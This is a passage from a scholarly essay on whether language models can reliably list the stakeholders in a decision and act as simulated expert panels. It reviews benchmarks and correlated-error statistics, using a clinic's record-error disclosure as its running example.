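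| Accountable verification | People alone debate and decide, and they record reasons and dissent by name | A doctor, a nurse and a patients' representative meet without the model and minute who disagreed |
| Feedback and revision | The organisation monitors the results and revises or revokes the procedure if they differ from what it expected | The clinic counts returned letters, calls and newly discovered harm, and reviews the procedure after a month |

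Under these conditions, a multi-stakeholder procedure's verdict is only a draft. The committee may use the model's list of parties, but it must give its own argument for its decision.

Committees may simply approve what the model suggests, which Rivelli regards as the most serious practical objection. Rivelli proposes that the model draft several competing procedures, so that the committee has to compare them, and that the committee write out its reasons and be free to reject every draft. These precautions are sensible, but Rivelli offers no experiment to show that they work, and a model that drafts every option still influences which ones the committee overlooks.

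The ban on treating a model's output as a reason is harder to accept. Rivelli argues that a model can display an argument, but only a person can assert it and take responsibility for it. Rivelli is right about responsibility, but if a hospital holds a copy of the wrong allergy note, that is a reason to warn the patient, whether a person or a model noticed it. In practice the disagreement is small, because somebody at the clinic has to confirm that the copy exists before acting.

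According to the fifth view, the conditions do not go far enough, because three managers could satisfy all five without speaking to a single patient. Rivelli responds to the charge of elitism by saying that the conditions are a minimal core and that a citizens' jury could join the human-only stage. People who hold the fifth view would require such a jury wherever the affected people can be reached.

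### Prompting people or replacing them

Whether a simulation replaces people depends largely on what happens when a real person contradicts it. The students in *The Empty Chair* could ignore a persona, and members of a group using the Habermas Machine can reject a statement that the system predicted they would like. In Cooper and Velásquez's debate, the agents' acceptance is the final result, and the process gives no one a chance to contradict it.

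The purpose of the simulation also matters. Wang and colleagues consider replacing people most harmful when an answer can be true only if it comes from a member of the group, such as an answer about what it is like to be a woman in America. They are more tolerant of using personas to widen a range of ideas, but found that this doesn't require demographic identities. Random personas, with details such as a favourite meal or a cat called George, produced the widest range of answers on three of the four models. Demographic labels also led to stereotyped answers, some of which GPT-4 opened with "Hey girl!" when answering as a Black woman.

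A developer who only wants a longer list of concerns could therefore vary the personas' habits and circumstances, and leave out race and disability unless the decision depends on them. At the clinic, one persona might work nights and sleep while the appointments line is open, and another might share an email address with her husband. Even without believing that these people exist, the manager can see that a letter should offer more than one way to reply, or that an email might reach the wrong reader.

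She does need to know which entries on the list are guesses. The model could mark each concern as confirmed by a patient, reported by staff or imagined, and keep those labels in the final report. Without them, an imagined concern about distrust could look as well supported as a complaint the clinic had received.

Easy simulation may still make people less willing to ask real people. Wang and colleagues cite a warning by Geddes that once prediction is easy, letting individuals decide for themselves will feel increasingly burdensome. To counter this, the procedure could return its verdict along with the guess that the verdict most depends on, and suggest who could check that guess. For the manager, the guess might be that patients who have left would accept a letter instead of a call, and she could ask the patients' group about this before sending any letters.

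## Do models find the parties and concerns that matter?

All five views depend on a list of parties, since even a manager who intends to ask real people has to know whom to ask. Narration-of-Thought nearly eliminated traces that named at most one party, but naming more parties doesn't ensure that a model includes the one with the most to lose.

### Four errors

The simplest error is to leave a party out. Suppose a care home copied a resident's wrong allergy note from a clinic onto its own medicine charts. A model that considers only the clinic's patients and staff won't list the care home nurses who rely on those charts.

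A model can also invent a party. If it lists "patients who had an allergic reaction", it assumes that some patients reacted, though the clinic's check found no evidence of this.

A model can split one party into several, or merge several into one. Listing the clerk under two names doubles the clerk's weight when a rule adds up the scores. Merging may be more dangerous. The entry "patients whose files may have been wrong" combines two groups that the software error affected differently. Some files gained another person's allergy note, so a doctor might refuse those patients a drug they could safely take. Other files lost a note, so a doctor might prescribe those patients a drug that could kill them. Patients whose files lost a note probably need a phone call this week, and a single entry for both groups hides that.

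Finally, a model can identify the right party but get their concern wrong. It might write that the daughter of a patient who died wants compensation, when she actually wants to know whether the error had anything to do with his death.

Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. The manager can spot a duplicate by reading the list, and she can check an invented party against the records. An omission is harder to notice because the list doesn't show what is missing, and only the daughter can say whether the model has understood her.

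### Comparing a model's list with a reference list

The most direct way to find omissions is to check the model's answer against a reference list. Ofsa and Topcu (2025) did this for an engineering problem in *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for the stakeholders of a proposed crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres, and compared 25 answers with a reference list of 12 stakeholders. They marked each entry in the answers as correct, over-specified or wrong, and counted the stakeholders the model missed.

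The model found about seven of the 12 on average, but which ones it found varied between answers. Only NASA's administration and the mission's operations teams appeared in every answer. Few entries were plainly wrong, but more were too narrow, such as a single NASA research programme instead of mission operations as a whole. The model was good at naming people and organisations but poor at naming external systems and environments, although the prompt had mentioned both.

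Some of those misses don't matter for a moral judgement, because a communications network has no interests. The model is also several generations old. But since its answers vary, an easy precaution would be to run the prompt several times and merge the lists. This would recover parties that the model names only occasionally, though not those it never names, and someone would have to remove the duplicates.

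Newer models do much better on a related task. MoReBench is a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote scoring criteria, each stating a point that a good analysis should make. Usually a model analyses the dilemma freely and another model checks how many of the points it made. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) instead asked models to write such criteria. On 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of the philosophers' points this way, compared with 71% in its free analyses. GPT-5.4 rose from 68% to 88%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 72% to 84%.

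This is good evidence for the first view's claim that models contain knowledge they leave out of their answers unless prompted for it. However, LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, also reached 81%. Either listing relevant points is easy for almost any model, or the check was lenient enough to count vague criteria as matches for specific ones.

Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the philosophers or only the models had made. They used 11 models and chose 100 cases where the philosophers seemed to have made many points that the models had missed. Another model sorted the points by type.

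| Kind of point | Made only by the philosophers | Made only by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and limits of perspective | 285 | 829 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations of a role | 176 | 173 |

The models made more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers (5,748 against 2,542), but most of the extra points were advice on how to reason, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. On consequences, which come closest to stakeholders' concerns, the models and the philosophers missed about as many of each other's points. On average, a model missed about 2.3 of the philosophers' points per case.

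The finer categories suggest that models tend to overlook effects on careers, money or reputation, where the philosophers added 152 points and the models 85, and on institutions or the public, where the counts were 198 and 135. The models more often added points about deception (185 against 23) and dignity (50 against 4). At the clinic, a model might write that silence deceives the patients but omit that a clerk named in the letter could struggle to find another job.

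### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Someone has already selected the facts that matter in MoReBench dilemmas and in the clinic case, whose summary states what the check missed. A real manager might paste in forty emails about the software change, and the model would have to find the one in which a technician mentions that the search skipped archived records.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested how much this editing helps. Six models and a group of lay people answered the same questions about 12 published scenarios, three of them from DailyDilemmas. They named the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a judgement, and identified what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

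For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 everyday narratives from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove morally loaded words that might give the answer away. A moral philosopher then chose the best 12. The relevant features were now mixed with irrelevant details. Professional philosophers also answered this time, and 586 new assessors compared the answers.

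The table shows how well each model picked out the relevant features. The scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from paired comparisons. The lay answers are set at zero. A score of +0.33 means that assessors would prefer the model's answer to the lay answer about 58% of the time, and a score of −0.35 means about 41%.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant detail |
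|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | No significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 |

Four models beat the lay answers on the published scenarios, but none did on the new ones, where three were significantly worse. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting the features. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions, so the weakness seems to lie at the start of the process, when the concerns are listed.

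The size of the effect is uncertain. Kilov and colleagues compared each model's first answer with the lay answer they judged best out of several. This put the models at a disadvantage in both experiments, so it can't by itself explain the reversal. The two experiments also used different scenarios and respondents, and mostly different nationalities of assessor. GPT-4o was among the models that did not fall behind, but it had rewritten the new scenarios, and working on its own prose may have helped it.

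The assessors often disagreed, too. In the average comparison, 73% sided with the majority, while eight people flipping coins would average 64%. The philosophers scored no higher than the lay people, which could mean that training in ethics doesn't help with this task or that it helps in ways lay assessors don't notice.

Few other studies test this skill. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Almost all the papers gave models the relevant features ready-made. By the survey's count, only one required models to extract what mattered from a raw stream of information. Twenty-three tested in some way whether models could tell which facts were important, though some only varied a scenario and checked whether the answer changed. Three tested whether a model recognised that it needed more information.

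Irrelevant material can also affect the judgement directly. According to Zhu and Lazar, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that incidental emotional content shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

Seth Lazar co-wrote the optimistic study, the pessimistic one and the survey. The two experiments don't really conflict. Zhu and Lazar tested recent models on tidy cases, while Kilov and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on untidy ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model can do well on tidy cases and still fail when it must work out for itself what matters. Until someone tests recent models on untidy cases, the high coverage in MoReBench is probably an upper limit on what a busy manager should expect.

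### Scenarios that models wrote

The evidence that Narration-of-Thought produces longer lists has a further limitation, because a model wrote the scenarios. Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, explain how GPT-4 produced each one:

1. GPT-4 received an everyday action, such as eating food one dislikes, and wrote a three-sentence dilemma ending in a question with two possible answers.
2. For each answer, it wrote an 80-word story in which things turn out badly.
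3. It named the parties involved in each story, directly or indirectly.
4. It assigned human values to each party.

In the food example, a guest dislikes a dish that a friend has cooked and must decide whether to eat it. The guest and the friend are the direct parties, and the other people at dinner are indirect parties. Eating the dish is linked to the friend's care in preparing it, and refusing is linked to the guest's honesty. Chiu and colleagues then classified the values using five theories, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs. More than 40% of the values related to self-esteem, and few related to physical needs such as food.

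DailyDilemmas generated over 50,000 dilemmas, removed values that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, and sampled 1,360 dilemmas across 17 topics. Unusual concerns were therefore likely to disappear. As a check, the researchers retrieved the three most similar dilemmas for each of 30 Reddit posts and judged about half of these dilemmas to be similar to the post. For five closely matching posts, readers' comments reflected 60% of the values GPT-4 had assigned. This gives some support to the values, but nobody asked the people in the posts whether any parties were missing.

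*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) introduced UniMoral, which relied more on people. A Llama model wrote 144 scenarios by combining 16 dilemmas from psychology with nine factors, such as emotions, legality and relationships. It also wrote two possible actions for each scenario, and a later version of the model rephrased 200 dilemmas from Reddit. Crowd workers in six languages then chose an action, described its consequences and rated how much each factor had influenced them. These ratings record what people cared about, but the workers had only read the scenarios and weren't parties to them. They also rated a fixed list of factors and weren't asked who was affected.

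Three small models did worse on the Reddit dilemmas than on the ones from psychology, especially when they had to name the factor or principle behind someone's choice. Kumar and Jurgens attribute this to the noise and ambiguity of real life. Llama had already cleaned up the posts, so the originals might have been even harder.

Omissions are hard to detect when a model writes the scenarios. GPT-4 wrote each dilemma before it listed the parties, but the same tendencies shaped both. If it tends to leave out night cleaners, for example, few of its dilemmas will involve them, and tests based on those dilemmas won't reveal that other models leave them out too. A developer who used GPT-4's lists as an answer key would mostly be measuring agreement with GPT-4.

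The comparison between prompts is still fair because Cooper and Velásquez tested every prompt on the same scenarios, but it cannot show how many parties are missing from a list of five.

### Concerns that change with the perspective

Prompting a model to consider a decision from each party's position can help find that party's concerns. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) tested how this changes the risks a model reports. It covered three AI systems: one that decides whether someone needs surgery, one that blocks suspicious bank transactions, and one that drives a car. For each system, GPT-4o named three groups of users, three groups the system affects directly, and three it affects indirectly.

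The prompt therefore fixed the length of the list regardless of the case. For the surgery system, it produced three groups of patients, namely those requiring surgery, those with chronic conditions and those with acute injuries. One person could belong to all three, but there is no separate entry for a healthy patient whom the system wrongly sends for surgery. *ECHO* (2025) has a similar overlap in its example of an AI system that screens job candidates. A model listed applicants in general and applicants from marginalised groups separately, and the researchers kept both when they cut the list to four. That split is reasonable if biased data harms some applicants in ways it doesn't harm others, as long as nobody later counts the same applicant twice.

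Yadav and colleagues wrote a short description for each party, such as "surgeons using" the system, and reworded it in six ways. For each wording, a tool based on a language model picked risks from IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a fixed catalogue. They counted a risk for a party only if the tool picked it for every wording that produced any risks. They recorded a conflict whenever a risk counted for some parties but not others.

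| System | Parties | Risks | Risks with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 |
| Self-driving vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 |
| Surgery | 9 | 47 | 10 |

They conclude that a stakeholder's perspective significantly influences which risks the model perceives. It probably does, but this measure can't separate perspective from chance. If the tool reported a risk 90% of the time whichever party the description named, it would report that risk under all six wordings for a given party only 53% of the time. With nine parties, at least two would differ in more than 99% of cases. A risk that the tool rarely reported would be missed in at least one wording for every party, and so count as agreement. A useful control would be to enter the same party nine times and count the conflicts.

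Even if perspective had a real effect, that would not show that the model gave each party the right concern. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they consulted no surgeons or patients. The catalogue lists risks of AI systems, such as biased data or unexplainable output, so a patient's fear of waking up during the operation could not have appeared.

The explanations may be more useful than the counts. For each party and risk, the system writes a rule that gives the reasons for and against its label. It then looks for two parties where a reason for one party's label is a reason against the other's. For example, one party might see no risk because a person reviews every decision, while another sees a risk despite the review. Someone could then check how thorough the review is.

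### Who belongs on the list?

To count the parties a model has missed, evaluators first have to decide which ones it should have named. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) asks whether everyone is a stakeholder in an AI system that is open to the public. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that naming everyone such a system indirectly affects can seem impossible, and offers no formula for choosing among them. It suggests considering who has little say in the decision, who is most likely to be harmed now or later, and who might benefit without anyone intending it.

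The narrowest approach lists only the people the decision affects directly. The list would be short, and most of the people on it could be asked to check it, but it would leave out the clinic's future patients.

The usual argument for including animals is that an interest counts because things can go well or badly for whoever has it, whatever their species. The view that human interests should come first is about how much weight animals should get, and gives no reason to leave them off the list. Future people raise a different difficulty, because the further off they are, the more generally the model has to describe their concerns.

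The case for listing institutions is weaker. Listing the clinic is useful mainly as a reminder to ask which people depend on it, and those people can then replace it on the list. If an AI agent had moved the clinic's records, the case for listing it alongside the clerk would depend on whether it has interests, that is, whether things can go well or badly for it. Nobody has a reliable way to find out whether current AI systems have interests.

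It seems sensible to include doubtful cases and mark them as doubtful. Listing a party only ensures that somebody considers it, and its weight can be decided later. This works less well under the worst-off rule, where one doubtful entry could decide the judgement.

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that models were good at recognising statements that discriminate against animals but often treated them as acceptable, especially those about farmed animals. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes ANIMA, a set of 26 questions covering 13 aspects of moral reasoning about animals. A related test, MORU, covers humans and digital minds.

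MANTA comes closest to testing whether models include animals unprompted. According to *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), it uses ordinary requests that affect an animal's welfare without saying so, and records whether the model mentions the animal's welfare. It then tests whether the model keeps its position through three rounds of counterarguments. A similar test could ask for a list of stakeholders in a restaurant's new menu and record whether the model includes the hens. None of these benchmarks scores such a list, and evidence on whether models include future people is even harder to find.

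A model's answer would also depend on the prompt and its training. For example, Fulay and Roy's prompt required a name and demographic details for each missing stakeholder, which suits a facilities worker but practically rules out a local river or the students of 2080.

Training can affect the reasons a model gives. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes example answers about animals for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate such examples. One version appeals to suffering and sentience, and another replaces those appeals with practical reasons such as cost or cleanliness. A model trained on either version might advise someone to carry a harmless spider outside, but the spider counts as a stakeholder only if the reasons include its welfare. A reader who saw only the advice could not tell whether they did.

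### What a proper test would need

A good test would start with real cases and the original documents, including irrelevant emails. The people affected would write down who has something at stake and what each of them cares about before they see any model's list. Guardians or others who know them well could contribute for those who cannot take part. The results for those parties should be reported separately because they involve more guesswork.

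*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) uses simulated stakeholders to suggest risks of AI companions. It warns that simulations may miss harms rooted in culture, emotion or the experience of being marginalised, and recommends benchmarking the simulations against workshops with highly vulnerable people and with specialists such as mental health clinicians.

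The score should count omissions as well as entries. Suppose patients and staff at the clinic raise ten concerns between them. One model writes 20 entries that cover five of these, and another writes nine entries that cover eight. Counting only entries favours the first model, although it missed half of the concerns. The score should also weight each omission by its seriousness, using weights set in advance.

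The reference list also has to be specific. Zhu and Lazar had models rewrite 44% of MoReBench's criteria in more general terms, arguing that the originals were unfairly narrow, and the average score rose from 71 to 89 out of 100. Some of the originals may well have been unfair, but almost any model's list would satisfy a criterion as general as "considers the effects on patients", even a list that merges the patients who gained a false note with those who lost a true one.

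Entries that appear only on the model's list need to be checked before anyone marks them as inventions. The patients don't know that the search skipped archived records, so they may not think of the people whose files were in the archive. The testers could show these entries to the participants and ask whether the party exists and whether the concern is real.

The clinic could run a small version of this itself. It could ask a dozen patients and staff to write their own lists, run the model five times on the same documents, and look for concerns on those lists that are missing from all five answers.

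## Do simulated experts match real experts and err independently?

Once the manager has a complete list of parties, she might have a simulated bioethicist, lawyer and patient advocate judge the case. Their agreement should reassure her only if each is usually right about this kind of question and they don't all go wrong on the same cases, because experts who share a mistake will also agree.

### Comparisons with ethicists

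Direct comparisons between models and professional ethicists seem to be rare and measure less than one might expect. *Advancing Automated Ethical Profiling in SE*, by Migliarini, Memon and colleagues, gave 16 models and three academic ethicists the same 30 everyday scenarios. Each respondent chose whether utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics best fitted the scenario, decided whether the action was acceptable under that theory, and explained why. On average, 73.3% of the models chose the most popular theory, and 86.7% gave the more popular answer on acceptability.

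Both percentages measure agreement among the models, not with the ethicists. Their baseline is also high, because if 16 models answered yes or no by tossing coins, the larger side would contain about 60% of them on average.

To compare the two groups, the researchers checked whether the scenarios that divided the models also divided the ethicists, which was true of some. They print full results for three scenarios:

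| Scenario | Models' top theory | Ethicists' top theory | Models who accept it | Ethicists who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a postal clerk give out queue numbers | Utilitarianism (7 of 16) | Virtue ethics (2 of 3) | 16 of 16 | 3 of 3 |
| Giving a little money to Wikipedia | Utilitarianism (8 of 16) | Utilitarianism (3 of 3) | 15 of 16 | 2 of 3 |
| Handing a lost wallet to the police | Deontology (12 of 16) | Deontology (2 of 3) | 16 of 16 | 2 of 3 |

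One ethicist did not accept handing in the wallet, which probably reflects the wording of the question more than the ethicist's view of returning wallets. The ethicists' choices of theory are also a poor benchmark. Often only two of the three agreed, and three people choosing at random among three theories would average 63% on the same measure of agreement. All three had also co-written earlier papers on the questionnaire behind the scenarios. Migliarini and colleagues themselves stress that agreement is not the same as correctness.

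Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, collected 196 dilemmas with written expert opinions and tested four models on 51 of them, all about scientific research. Models sorted each expert's opinion under five headings, such as key factors and proposed resolution. The tested models wrote under the same headings, and software scored how similar their texts were to the experts'. Overall scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.45, and scores were lowest for proposed resolutions, at 0.25 to 0.30.

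These scores don't show whether a model reached the expert's verdict, because opposite verdicts can share almost all their words, as in "The clinic should tell its former patients" and "The clinic should not tell its former patients." Four people without expertise also answered each dilemma. The models' answers were much closer to the experts' in wording than these people's answers were, but their lead was smaller in meaning, so some of it was probably stylistic.

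In one dilemma, a senior researcher takes credit for a graduate student's discovery. The expert explains why no formula could settle who deserves the credit and, instead of deciding himself, recommends that experienced scientists from outside the dispute hear both sides. A simulated ethicist on a panel that must vote for one of three lettered options cannot give this kind of answer, though it may be the most expert one available.

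Readers can also rate the advice. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. This is evidence of perceived expertise, because readers can judge whether advice is clear and considerate, but those who need advice probably can't reliably tell whether it is correct. The clinic manager might prefer a simulated lawyer's friendly page to a real lawyer's dense memo, even if only the memo mentioned a legal deadline.

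Legal and medical knowledge is easier to check. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. Expert personas probably add little to such knowledge, since in earlier tests they changed a model's style more than its accuracy.

### Are there moral experts to simulate?

Whether a simulated ethicist matches a real one matters only if real ethicists offer something other people lack. Peter Singer argued in "Moral Experts" (1972) that they do, because someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather the facts and think about them, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who doesn't. For example, a bioethicist who has handled other disclosure cases would notice at once if the manager treated "we found no harm" as if it meant "there was no harm".

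The main objection is that nobody can check an ethicist's record as they can a weather forecaster's, because no comparable test shows whether a philosopher is wrong about lying. Equally well-trained philosophers also defend incompatible theories, so some must be wrong about fundamental questions. Other critics object to deferring to ethicists, since someone who keeps a promise only because an ethicist said so seems not to understand why promises matter. This objection is weaker when a manager wants to hear the arguments and then decide for herself.

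In a 2015 paper, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophical training protects people from irrelevant influences. They varied the order in which philosophers and other academics read versions of the trolley problem, where saving several people means sacrificing one. They also described the same public health programmes either by the lives they would save or by the deaths they would allow. Order and wording affected philosophers at least as much as the other academics. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues were no less affected, and neither were those the experimenters encouraged to reflect before answering.

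These results are hard to reconcile with giving special trust to an ethicist's immediate verdict. They count less against the kind of expertise Singer described, which involves gathering facts and testing arguments over a longer period, but there is little evidence for that expertise either. In the experiment by Kilov and colleagues, lay assessors judged philosophers to be no better than lay people at identifying the morally relevant features of a case.

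A panel should therefore treat its simulated ethicist differently from its simulated doctor. People can check the doctor's claim that a missing allergy note can kill, and a doctor's training is a reason to believe it even before they do. The ethicist's opinion should carry as much weight as the argument behind it, which the manager can assess herself.

A single ethicist persona also hides disagreement within the profession, because it gives one answer even when real bioethicists might disagree over whether to write to every patient. The manager would learn more from an estimate of how many would take each side, along with the best argument for each. The estimate could also be tested by asking some bioethicists.

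### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for consulting several experts goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It makes these assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct.
- Every judge has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer, and p is above one half.
- The judges' votes are independent, so one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely.

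If the number of judges is odd, a larger panel's majority is then more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the panel grows. With three judges, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.7, this gives 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

| Each judge is right | Three judges | Five judges | Eleven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
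| 70% of the time | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

In the second row, a larger panel is less accurate. A model that is right about most moral questions may still get most questions of a particular kind wrong, such as those where the common opinion in its training data is mistaken. On those questions, adding personas would make the wrong verdict more likely and perhaps more convincing.

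The theorem also applies only when the question has a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues believe that moral dilemmas seldom have one. Someone who agrees can still use a panel to find out what is widely acceptable, but the theorem gives no reason to think the majority is right. The manager's choice between three options is less of an obstacle, because versions of the theorem cover several options, provided that each judge is more likely to vote for the correct one than for any of the others.

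### How many opinions is a panel worth?

Independence is the assumption that simulated panels violate most clearly, and a short derivation shows how much this costs. Let n experts each estimate the same number, for example the probability that writing to the affected patients is right. Each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the panel's average is:

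(1/n²) × ( nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ² ) = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The first term in the brackets comes from the experts' individual errors, and the second from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of experts. If m experts were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten experts at r = 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones.

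| Correlation between errors | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several members of one household, who tend to give similar answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies it to panels of models that grade other models' answers and derives the same ceiling.

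The formula is exact for averages, but the accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how the errors overlap. Suppose three experts judge ten cases. Each pair of experts is wrong on two cases that the third gets right, and all three are right on the remaining four. Each expert is therefore right on six cases, but the majority is right on only four. The correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.17, so the formula counts the panel as 2.25 independent opinions, even though its majority vote is less accurate than any one of its members.

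### Personas on one model

A persona changes the model's instructions but not its training or the facts in the prompt. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), named after the trick of posing as many people at once, analyses what this does to a panel. It separates two sources of error. The evidence itself is imperfect, with error variance σ², and every agent that reads it inherits that error. Each agent also makes mistakes in reading the evidence, with variance ν², and agents on the same model share a fraction γ of this second variance. However many agents there are, the information in their combined answers cannot exceed:

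1 / (σ² + γν²)

If both variances are 1 and agents share half of the second, the ceiling is 0.67. A single agent already provides 0.5, so a thousand personas would provide only about a third more than one agent. At the clinic, if the manager's prompt wrongly states that the search covered archived records, the simulated lawyer and the simulated advocate will both rely on that error. Adding more personas won't correct the error, but consulting a real records clerk might.

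Measurements on tasks with known answers suggest that a large part of the error is shared. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth only 1.10 independent ones. On three other data sets, the correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.91.

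In *Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026), a model generates five medical specialists to suit a case, and they propose diagnoses, challenge one another and rank the results. The correlation between agents' errors was 0.690 when they had the same persona and 0.648 when they had different ones. By the formula, a panel of five is equivalent to 1.33 independent opinions with the same persona and 1.39 with different ones.

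The panels still found more of the correct diagnoses than a single agent did, by 4 to 12 percentage points, on every model except the smallest. Coburn and colleagues report that neither a single agent working through the same rounds nor repeated sampling from one model matched the gain. This is not very surprising, because the specialists were mainly compiling a list. A specialist who thinks of a rare disease can add it even if the other four never considered it, whereas a simple vote would discard it. The measure also ignores wrong diagnoses, and the final round's instructions explicitly call for dangerous diagnoses that the panel may have missed.

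Personas may therefore be more useful for adding considerations than for voting. The simulated lawyer's point about confidentiality at the clinic is just as strong even though the other two personas overlooked it.

Some personas also err more independently than others. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a system in which an advocate, a domain expert and a skeptic, all run on one model, check whether evidence supports a claim. The advocate's and domain expert's errors had a correlation of 0.858. The skeptic's errors had a correlation of 0.645 with the domain expert's and 0.516 with the advocate's, and the correlation with the advocate's fell to 0.288 on one data set. An instruction to doubt seems to change a model's judgements more than an instruction to be an expert. But the system took a majority vote before the skeptic could use its veto, so the two similar personas could decide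 the result.

### Panels of different models

Running each simulated expert on a different company's model makes their errors less correlated, but still far from independent. In the estimation study, the correlation between errors fell from 0.906 to 0.591 when the answers came from different models, which made 30 answers equivalent to 1.65 independent opinions instead of 1.10.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate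 models, even when they came from different companies.

Random choice is a generous baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, people included. It also matters that accurate models agree more often simply because they are more often right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore use a measure called CAPA, which removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

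CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and err independently, they should agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, or 65.3% in total. If they instead agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA is about 0.42. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so it also depends on whether the models are equally confident.

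Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose with accuracy across 130 models, even between models from different developers. They warn that this could undermine juries of models, since the remaining mistakes are harder to find and more widely shared. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the trend may not have continued, but it gives no reason to expect that better models will make panels more independent.

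*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, and differences in item difficulty explained only 7% of that gap.

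When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the near-certainty that nine independent votes would justify. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. One of them, the Dawid–Skene method, uses expectation-maximisation, which Yuan and colleagues also use to learn their weights.

Some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings, because the answer key was a majority opinion. Human annotators aren't fully independent either. Kohli gives them between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three data sets, presumably for groups the same size as the panel. By that measure, a group of people provides about twice as much independent judgement as the mixed panel of models.

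Mixing models does not usually beat the best model in the mix:

| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

In the study of Colombian law, 98.4% of the questions got a right answer from at least one model. Voting could not pick out those right answers because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average.

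But using the best model requires knowing which one it is. The researchers knew because they had an answer key, which the clinic manager doesn't have. A mixed panel protects her from relying entirely on a poor model.

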